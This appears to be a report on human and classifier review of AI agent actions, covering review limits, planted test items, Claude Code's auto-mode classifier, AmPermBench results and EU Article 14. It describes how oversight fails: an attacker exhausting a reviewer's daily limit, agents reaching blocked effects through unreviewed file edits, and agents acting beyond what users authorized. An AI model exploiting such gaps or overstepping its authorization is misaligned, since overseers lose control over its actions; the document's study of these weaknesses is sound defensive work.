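An operator who wants to send fewer actions to a reviewer has to decide which ones are safe enough to leave out. Turan labeled the 125 actions alone, then had a language model label them as three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

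The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. If every other action went to a person, the same agent would produce 80 decisions under the cautious view and 38 under the pragmatic one. Turan's tired reviewer, with a capacity of 25, would catch about 65% of evenly spread dangerous actions in the longer queue and 95% in the shorter one. But the shorter queue would leave out at least 42 actions that the cautious reviewer would send to a person.

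Turan simulated these reviewers and gave them different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable. The κ of 0.52 doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree. Atkinson offers some evidence from people doing related work. In a simulator, 13 qualified plant operators went through the same scenario and rated the same 28 alarms, from "action" (the operator had to act) to "nuisance". All 13 rated one of the alarms "action". For another, five chose "action", three "check", four "noted" and one "nuisance".

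Overall agreement was very low, at 0.175 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. Agreement among six operators in a second scenario was 0.196. The operators were rating usefulness, not danger, and had no instructions on how to apply the categories, so training might have brought their ratings closer together. Still, they all worked at the same plant and had at least three years' experience. A company shouldn't assume that reviewers who do the same job agree on which actions are risky.

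### What happens to items over the limit?

A limit also needs a rule for the items beyond it. Suppose a reviewer with a limit of 20 decision items receives 40 on a busy day. The 20 items over the limit contain two targets and 18 harmless actions. Anyone who reviews them spends three minutes on each, catches half of the targets and wrongly refuses one in 18 harmless actions. The penalties below count each false alarm as 1 and leave out reviewing time and delay.

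| Rule for the 20 extra items | Targets let through | Harmless actions refused | Reviewing time | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the same reviewer | 1 | 1 | 60 minutes, later | 2 | 100 |
| Go to another reviewer | 1 | 1 | 60 minutes | 2 | 100 |
| Refuse by default | 0 | 18 | None | 18 | 18 |
| Review 5 at random, run the rest | 1.75 | 0.25 | 15 minutes | 2 | 173.5 |
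| Run without review | 2 | 0 | None | 2 | 198 |

Waiting for approval is the natural choice when an action is hard to undo, but the wait grows steeply as the reviewer approaches full capacity. If a reviewer does nothing but review, takes three minutes per item on average, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait before review of about 3 minutes at 10 items per hour, 12 minutes at 16 and 57 minutes at 19. At 20 or more per hour, the backlog has no stable size. A sensible limit is therefore well below the number of decisions that would fill the reviewer's day.

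Items can wait after an occasional busy day, but not if more arrive every day than the reviewer can handle. If 40 items arrive each day and the reviewer handles 20, the backlog reaches 100 after five days, and someone will be tempted to clear it all at once. The delay can also make a decision outdated. A command to delete a branch may have been harmless on Monday, but by Thursday a colleague may have added work to it.

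Refusing by default lets no targets through, and when a miss counts as 99, it has by far the lowest total loss in the table. Reviewing the items does much worse because this reviewer lets half of the targets through. With two targets and 18 harmless actions, refusing everything beats running everything whenever a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the calculation treats each refusal as a small, separate loss. If an agent can't get anything done in the afternoon, its users may turn approval off, as they had in 80 of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. Refusal can also do harm directly, for instance when it blocks the renewal of a security certificate that is about to expire.

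Sending the excess to another reviewer avoids both the backlog and the blanket refusals, but it takes a second person's time. In Turan's model, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches about 48% of dangerous actions spread evenly among 125 actions, while two reviewers who split the 125 catch about 77%, since each starts fresh. The model assumes that the second reviewer understands the work as well as the first, but the person who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant, and a colleague may have to ask. The clinician who missed an abnormal result among more than 200 notifications was covering for someone else.

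Reviewing a random sample takes little time but stops few targets. If the reviewer sees five of the 20 items, each target has a one-in-four chance of being among them, and the reviewer catches half of the targets seen, so seven in eight get through. Sampling is more useful for estimating how many targets the excess contains, provided the sample is random and someone examines it more carefully than usual. Learning much this way takes many days, because at 10% prevalence five items contain no target about 59% of the time. An operator could instead pick the items that look most dangerous, which would stop more targets but would not show how common targets are in the excess.

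The drawback of running the excess without review appears only when something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for actions that are easy to reverse, if someone can reliably tell which those are. Otherwise, an action's safety depends on when it arrives. If the limit is twenty decisions a day, a deletion that arrives twenty-first runs without review.

A fixed daily limit that lets the excess run also gives an attacker an easy way past the reviewer. If the limit is 20 reviews, anyone who can make the agent propose 20 harmless actions in the morning can use up the day's reviews, and whatever the agent proposes in the afternoon, including a malicious action, will run. The attack took longer in Turan's simulation, where the attacker has to tire the reviewer first and the system escalated only 26% of harmless actions. The attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before a malicious one had any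 chance of approval, and about 250 to reach the maximum chance of 80%. If the actions over the daily limit waited instead of running, the attacker could delay the agent's work but could not get the malicious action past review.

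## Can test items, feedback or a second reader keep detection up?

People catch a larger share of targets when targets are common, so an operator could try adding planted test items. These are known targets, inserted to measure how many a reviewer catches or to keep the reviewer looking. Many airports already do this with X-ray images of luggage.

### Fictional threats in real bags

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

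Airports also use the hit rate on these images to judge screeners. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who scores below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. US airports check scores every month against a target that the government keeps secret, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office.

Outsiders have little evidence on whether the system improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found better detection at airports that had adopted it than at those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt the system may differ from the others in other ways. The US performance data are classified, and GAO found that some airports failed to report results between 2009 and 2014.

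The scores probably overstate how well screeners detect threats. At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the others would be about 82%. However, the raters were looking for flaws and may notice fewer at work.

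Screeners who do well on the fictional threats also tend to do well on a certification test, so the scores can still help compare screeners. But a hit rate doesn't measure false alarms, and a screener could raise it by flagging more bags.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in the laboratory and called rarity a "stubborn source of errors" in the title of their 2007 paper. Chen and Howe (2016) describe these attempts in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Making people search for longer did not help with difficult searches. Adding a second, more common target helped only if it was the same kind of object as the rare one. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

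Short bursts of frequent targets worked better. Participants searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a weapon. At ten points, the researchers inserted 40 more bags, half of them with a weapon, and told participants after each answer whether they were right. The miss rate for the rare weapons was then no higher than for the frequent ones. Participants also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion for reporting a weapon.

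Two later studies, one of airport screeners and one of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved d′ as well. But according to Chen and Howe, a burst's effect fades within a few dozen items. The bursts also added 400 bags to the original 1,000, or 40% more work.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and scattered targets helped about as much as a burst. In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O in 150 displays, 30 of which had one. Adding 50 displays with planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, or fewer than two more of the 30, while false alarms stayed below 2%. Planting helped even when participants did not learn which displays were tests, so seeing more targets probably mattered more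 than the feedback.

The gain did not extend to other targets. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found no more of the Os than before, and vice versa. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting drew people's eyes toward shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often. T and O were chosen to look different, though, so planted guns might still help people find other guns, or even knives.

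The content of feedback also matters. Feedback on every real item tends to go with a stricter criterion for reporting a target, but Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments that lowered the criterion by exaggerating how many targets people had missed. In a simulated mammography task, this made people so ready to report cancer that the usual prevalence effect reversed. An operator could hardly lie to reviewers in this way, since they might spend hours looking for damage that never happened, but planted items would allow it to give them honest feedback about misses.

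### Picking the most suspicious item

Another remedy is to change the question that people answer when they search. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, by Taylor and colleagues, reports three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. Participants showed a strong prevalence effect under normal instructions. When they instead had to pick the object most like the target in every display, whether or not it contained a target, the researchers could no longer detect the effect.

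This method makes people pick something from every display, including the harmless ones, so Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people decided whether the object they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the prevalence effect returned in that step.

A reviewer of staged actions could pick the most suspicious action from each batch instead of judging each action alone. The example queue has 20 decision items a day, or two batches of ten, and 10% of the items are targets. If the reviewer always picked a target when a batch had one, about three-quarters of the picks would be targets. Targets would then be common in the second step, unlike in the experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva, where each display produced one pick, so targets were no more common among the picks than among the displays. Nobody appears to have tried this with agents. It would suit only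 actions that can wait for a batch to fill, and the reviewer would still have to check the other nine for a second target.

### Combining nine judgments

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested planted items and pooled judgments together. They recruited 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Users judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous cells. The researchers wanted labels for two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were test images, and only these had feedback and counted toward the prizes.

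The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the test images, and users gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. When blasts made up 20% of the test images, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images to be labeled and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. At 50%, they missed fewer blasts but wrongly flagged more healthy cells.

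Feedback may not be the only reason, because the change also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%. Prizes also depended only on the test images, so users in the 50% groups had less reason to lean toward "no".

Pooling nine users' answers produced the largest improvement, but only after a correction. The figures below are for the groups with 20% blasts in the test images.

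| How the researchers produced the label | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One user's answer | 35–40% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| One user's probability, corrected for that user | About 60% |
| Average of nine corrected probabilities | About 55% |
| The same average, corrected again for the group | About 9% |

The correction turns a stated probability p into a new probability f:

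ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The researchers chose α and β to fit the test images, whose answers they knew. In one set of averaged probabilities, about 75% of the cells that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were blasts. A 50% cut-off classed all of these cells as healthy, and the group correction moved many of them above it. If α is positive, the formula keeps the cells in the same order, so it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off.

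After the group correction, the false alarm rate was about 3% and the miss rate was 9%, which gives a d′ of about 3.2, compared with roughly 1.5 for one user. Lowering the cut-off alone could not have produced this improvement, because it would have raised false alarms much more. Averaging made it easier to tell blasts from healthy cells, and the correction then put the cut-off in a better place.

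For a single reviewer, the correction made misses more common. One likely reason is that when blasts are rare, an accurate probability that a doubtful cell is a blast is often below 50%. An operator with one reviewer could ask for probabilities and hold every action rated above, say, 20%, but would need known targets and known harmless actions to choose that threshold well. Copying the whole method would take nine people a combined nine hours a day to review the example queue's 20 decision items, at three minutes per decision.

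### When does a second reviewer help?

Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. Students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer, which for blasts was "no".

A rule that lets either reviewer stop an action works differently. The table assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

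| Each reviewer misses | Two reviewers, either can refuse | Three reviewers, majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 86% | 74% | 95% |

If three reviewers missed problems as often as the testers in Anthropic's coding study, they would do worse by voting than one of them would alone. In this calculation, letting either of two reviewers refuse an action always reduces misses, but it also combines their false alarms. If each wrongly refuses one harmless action in 18, the pair refuses about 11% of harmless actions, compared with 6% for one reviewer.

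Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram and calls in a third if they disagree. This amounts to a majority vote of three, which helps detection if each radiologist catches most cancers and they make errors independently.

A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same targets. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. If each reviewer misses half of the targets, and the second also misses 80% of those the first missed, the pair misses 40% of targets, rather than the 25% expected if their misses were independent. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed, with one later study finding that it reduced the prevalence effect.

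A second reviewer helps when the two make different mistakes, which they can do even if both are reluctant to refuse. They are more likely to make the same mistakes if they see the same inadequate prompt. A second person who reads only "send `report.csv` to the auditor" is no more likely than the first to know that the file came from raw invoices. Giving that person the log or the user's original request would make more sense, though nobody appears to have tested this on agent approvals.

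Chen and Howe compared a second reader with planted targets. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the effort saved went into searching extra images that all contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. The researchers told participants about the extra targets because radiologists would have to know about them too.

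Planting increased both hits and false alarms. In the first experiment, the odds that it also improved d′ were only about 3 to 1, and a second experiment with more realistic images found no convincing improvement. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest difference could have escaped notice. The two arrangements had the same number of images but took different amounts of time. In the first experiment, people averaged 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when there were plants, and 13.5 seconds when there were none.

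### How many items would an operator have to plant?

The example queue has 2 targets among 200 items a day. Adding x planted targets raises the prevalence to 5% when

(2 + x) / (200 + x) = 0.05

which gives x = 8.4, so the operator needs nine. At three minutes each, they add 27 minutes to the hour that the reviewer already spends on decisions.

For a reviewer who recognizes notices at a glance, nine planted targets raise the share of decision items that are targets much further, from 10% to 38% (11 of 29). If the plants looked real, the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, would respond as follows.

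| Over fifty days | No planted targets | Nine planted targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets caught (of 100) | 46 | 77 |
| Harmless actions refused (of 900) | 16 | 96 |
| Extra reviewing time | None | 22.5 hours |

Planting test items would therefore catch 31 more real targets and stop 80 more harmless actions. Ignoring reading time, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. People usually shift their criterion less than the ideal reviewer does, so both increases would probably be smaller in practice.

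Measuring a miss rate takes fewer plants per day but a lot of patience. For a 95% interval of 10 percentage points either side, the number of planted targets needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / 0.1²

where m is the true miss rate. That comes to 97 planted targets if the reviewer misses half of them, 62 if the reviewer misses 20%, and 35 at 10%. An operator who doesn't know the miss rate in advance should plan for 97, which takes 11 working days at nine a day or nearly five months at one a day.

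Comparing miss rates takes more planted targets than estimating a single rate. To measure the difference between mornings and afternoons to within 10 percentage points, the operator may need 193 planted targets in each. Measuring a separate miss rate for each kind of action would also require a separate set of planted targets for each kind.

### Proposals for people who review agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks (including doing the same work without AI), and shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people. They would also separate roles so that nobody reviews an action whose approval would benefit them. They argue that measures like these keep working even when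 reviewers are too tired to judge well.

Their paper reports no experiment on reviewers. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its study to measure how often people missed it, but did not test whether planting such commands makes people catch more. No published trial appears to have tested rotation, compulsory breaks or separate roles with people who approve agent actions. Breaks have the best support from other work, since Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour rest.

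Separating roles would remove the reviewer's wish to see the task finished, which planting test items cannot do. But it would also take the decision away from the person who knows what the agent was asked to do. A programmer working alone has nobody else to make the decision, so the proposal mainly suits companies.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and employers may use the results for performance reviews. A reviewer who loses pay for missing planted commands could protect their score by refusing anything unusual or by learning what planted commands look like.

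### Would reviewers recognize the plants?

A command planted as a test has to fit the task. If a programmer has asked an agent to change the color of a button, a request to delete a customer database is obviously wrong. The programmer may refuse it and learn nothing about spotting a plausible mistake. If a third of the test commands were this obvious and a reviewer caught all of those, an overall detection rate of 50% would mean the reviewer caught only 25% of the rest.

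Planted test items work better when they are based on real cases. When Evans and colleagues slipped old mammograms into a clinic's daily work, no radiologist reported recognizing one. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center, whose staff compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases, began giving its analysts disguised tests in 2015. An operator could likewise adapt past incidents, such as the request to clean up old branches, to the reviewer's current project. The system must also ensure that approving a planted command has no effect, and tell the reviewer soon afterward that it was a test.

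If nine test items were planted in the example queue each day, 9 of the 11 targets would be tests. A reviewer who notices this may assume that any alarming command is another test. The reviewer would still be right to refuse it, but might not investigate why the agent proposed it, and could mistake a real attempt to delete a backup for a test.

Past incidents can't supply examples of failures that haven't happened yet. The students who saw only planted Ts got no better at finding Os, and planting only destructive commands may likewise not help a reviewer notice a leak of private data. Carefully rechecking a random sample of approved actions could reveal kinds of mistake nobody thought to plant, which the operator could then add to the tests.

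## What happens when a machine screens the items first?

A screening classifier is a model that judges staged actions before a human reviewer does, or in place of one. The best documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which takes the reviewer's place. When it blocks an action, it normally doesn't prompt anyone. An operator could instead have a person decide on the actions the classifier flags, but that design can stop far fewer targets.

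### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines the outcome. The user's own "allow" and "deny" rules come first, as in Manual mode, along with "ask" rules, which prompt the user. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that would permit almost anything, such as one for every Python command, but keeps narrow ones like `npm test`.

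Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the ones in its working folder without review. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect these edits later through version control, and that checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. A few protected locations are exceptions, including the folder that holds the version history and Claude Code's own settings. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

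The classifier receives the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier actions except simple lookups, and the user's messages, so it has the request that an ordinary permission prompt leaves out. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might argue for a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's request. Given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

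This design has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

The classifier reviews actions in two stages. In the first, it answers just yes or no and has instructions to err toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where it reasons about the same material before deciding.

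By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside, and running code straight from a download, among many other things. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific danger. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared version history) is not enough, because the user has to name the branch. If the user tells the agent "don't push", pushes are blocked until the user lifts the ban, but the ban can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message.

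When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The reviewer therefore has to decide just after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, and clicking "Yes" out of habit would override the classifier.

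### Error rates on three sets of actions

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: ordinary work by its employees, real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary work | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
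| Real overstepping | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the miss rate on real overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

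Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to force-push. Rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this did more harm than good.

A count of blocks does not show how many were correct. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

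Outside researchers have also got attacks past classifiers of this kind, including Anthropic's.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how much harm an action did, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

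These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't explain what makes the pipeline flag a session. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode and 63 in each did serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if a blocked attempt were enough to get a session flagged.

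The users and their work probably differed too. Auto mode was still optional, and some people turned it off for their riskiest tasks. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more work that can do serious damage. But auto mode lets agents work longer without a pause, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. The comparison covers only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

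Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that no reviewer saw. Many users had standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Part of auto mode's advantage could therefore come from checking commands that ran unchecked in manual mode. That is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

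Grading by a model creates a more specific problem, because the grader had to decide whether the user had asked for an action, and the classifier gets that judgment wrong more often than any other. If both models treat "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, the classifier lets the action through and the grader doesn't count it as unrequested harm. Such errors would hide harm especially in auto mode sessions, where the remaining actions are the ones the classifier accepted. Having people check a random sample from each mode would show how large this effect is.

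### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its test, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. Some prompts name an exact target, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each prompt, a fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorized. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in an isolated environment with simulated tools.

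The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
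| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions (36.8%) never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode treated this as routine editing. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using whatever tool was available, not trying to evade review. Auto mode still lets most edits in the working folder skip review, which is reasonable for source code but less so for a file that controls live systems.

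The classifier's results on the actions it did review are more troubling. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones (d′ of about −0.06), so it could not tell them apart. The pooled counts may make it look slightly worse than it was, because the agent retried some blocked restarts and each retry counted as another false alarm. In high-impact settings such as production, the classifier blocked a larger share of both unsafe and safe actions, including 35% of the safe ones.

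For whole tasks, auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a gain of four tasks out of 128.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. They tested one agent model on simulated tools in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's default model and its rules. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and it agreed with a human annotator on 44 of 50 actions. The study did not test human reviewers on the same actions, so they might have done better or worse than the classifier.

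A classifier's miss rate varies with the set of actions it is tested on. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial leaks, 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the tester study, 17% of real overstepping and 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed in AmPermBench. An operator needs to know which of these sets most resembles its own agent's mistakes.

### Putting a person behind the classifier

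Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are targets. A classifier catches 89% of targets, as Anthropic's did in the tester study, and flags 0.5% of harmless actions, an assumed rate close to the published 0.4%. It then flags

20 × 0.89 = 17.8 targets

9,980 × 0.005 = 49.9 harmless actions

The person receives about 68 items instead of 10,000, and the prevalence of targets rises from 0.2% to 26%. At three minutes per item, the reading time falls from 500 hours to less than three and a half. On average, 2.2 targets run without anyone seeing them.

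A reviewer who checks everything and refuses 13.6% of targets, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop 2.7 of the 20. If the classifier screens items first, the reviewer sees only the 17.8 targets it flags and must refuse 15.3% of them (2.72/17.8) to stop the same number.

| Arrangement | Items a person reads | Targets stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, refusing 13.6% of targets | 10,000 | 2.7 |
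| Classifier, then a person who refuses 13.6% of flagged targets | 68 | 2.4 |
| Classifier, then a person who refuses 50% | 68 | 8.9 |
| Classifier, then a person who refuses 80% | 68 | 14.2 |
| Classifier blocks everything it flags | 0 | 17.8 |

If the shorter list doesn't change how the reviewer behaves, screening saves a lot of time but stops slightly fewer targets. Anthropic's testers would have been just below the threshold, since they refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked.

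The last row also shows that a person reviewing the actions a classifier flags can release harmless ones but can only reduce the number of targets stopped. A reviewer who refuses 80% of flagged targets and 10% of flagged harmless actions releases 45 harmless actions and lets through 3.6 targets that the classifier would have blocked. Ignoring reading time, this is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could mean a deleted production database, it is better to let the block stand. Review is even less worthwhile if the agent can usually find another way after a block, because false alarms then do little harm.

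The operator can also choose how much to flag. These figures come from applying the error rates for ordinary work and real overstepping to the same 10,000 actions.

| Screening | Items flagged | Targets flagged (of 20) | Prevalence among flagged items | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 867 | 18.7 | 2.2% | 43 hours |
| Both stages | 57 | 16.6 | 29% | 2.8 hours |

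Using only the first stage would show the reviewer two more targets and about 800 more harmless actions. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built something similar before auto mode existed. Vorwerck reports that the prototype used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person through Slack. At that rate, 1,000 of the 10,000 actions would reach a person, and prevalence would be only 2% even if they included all 20 targets.

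All these gains depend on a classifier that can recognize the targets. A classifier with the error rates from AmPermBench would flag about 3,190 actions, and only 6 of them would be targets. Targets would make up 0.2% of the flagged actions, the same share as in the unscreened queue.

### Do reviewers catch more on an enriched list?

In theory, the rise in prevalence should greatly reduce misses. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, would miss 98% of targets when prevalence is 0.2% and 31% when it is 26%.

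But this assumes that the flagged items are as easy to judge as the rest. The classifier has already removed the obviously harmless actions. The harmless ones left looked dangerous enough to flag, and they may look dangerous to a person too. If the reviewer's d′ on the flagged items is only 1, the ideal miss rate is 70%.

Radiologists missed a smaller share of cancers in the laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer, which gives some support to the optimistic view. But the researchers had chosen the healthy scans. A program that removed the scans most likely to be normal would leave radiologists with the healthy scans that look most like cancer. Those would be harder to tell from cancer than an ordinary mix of healthy scans, so the miss rate might fall by less.

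Screening didn't help in Yan's study, the closest experiment with agents. People approved slightly more overreach when a model had concentrated it in fewer prompts. But overreach was already common without the screening, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if screening raised its prevalence from a fraction of a percent.

Reviewers may also respond to the classifier instead of the action. About three in four flagged items in the example are harmless, so a reviewer could learn to dismiss the flags, as prescribers often do with drug alerts. If the item includes the classifier's reason for the flag, the reviewer may adopt that reason without checking, much as the specialists who worked with Claude Code adopted the agent's arguments. Nobody appears to have measured either tendency in people who approve flagged agent actions. An operator could measure both by planting targets and harmless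 actions among the flagged items.

### Actions that pass unseen

The 2.2 targets that the classifier passes are among 9,932 approved actions. If someone carefully rechecked a random 500 of these, the chance of finding at least one target would be about one in nine. Random checks are therefore a slow way to discover that a classifier is missing targets.

Planted test items work better for a classifier than for a person, because an operator can run thousands of known targets through the classifier overnight without tiring reviewers or putting them under surveillance. But a test that included only shell commands would not have revealed that agents could do the same damage by editing a file.

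A classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. In auto mode, both are Claude models and both read the same request. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, but both models may still misread "clean up the PR" in the same way. The user knows what they meant, so when a request is vague, asking them one short question ("Only the local branches?") could prevent errors that neither a second model nor a colleague would catch.

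Some users review certain actions themselves, regardless of the classifier's output. A platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Nuro engineer who built the prototype reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Sorting actions by consequence in this way protects against the classifier's misses in those categories, but only if the users read the prompts properly. Such prompts may deserve more attention because there are few of them.

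### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

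Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, for example as a safety component. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

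High-risk uses include some in employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants could qualify, while one that fixes a programmer's code usually would not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems, and adding an approval step does not take a system out of that class.

An approval from someone who cannot judge the action would probably not satisfy Article 14. A reviewer who sees only "send `report.csv` to the auditor" can't tell that the file contains raw invoices, so the system has not enabled that person to detect the problem. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

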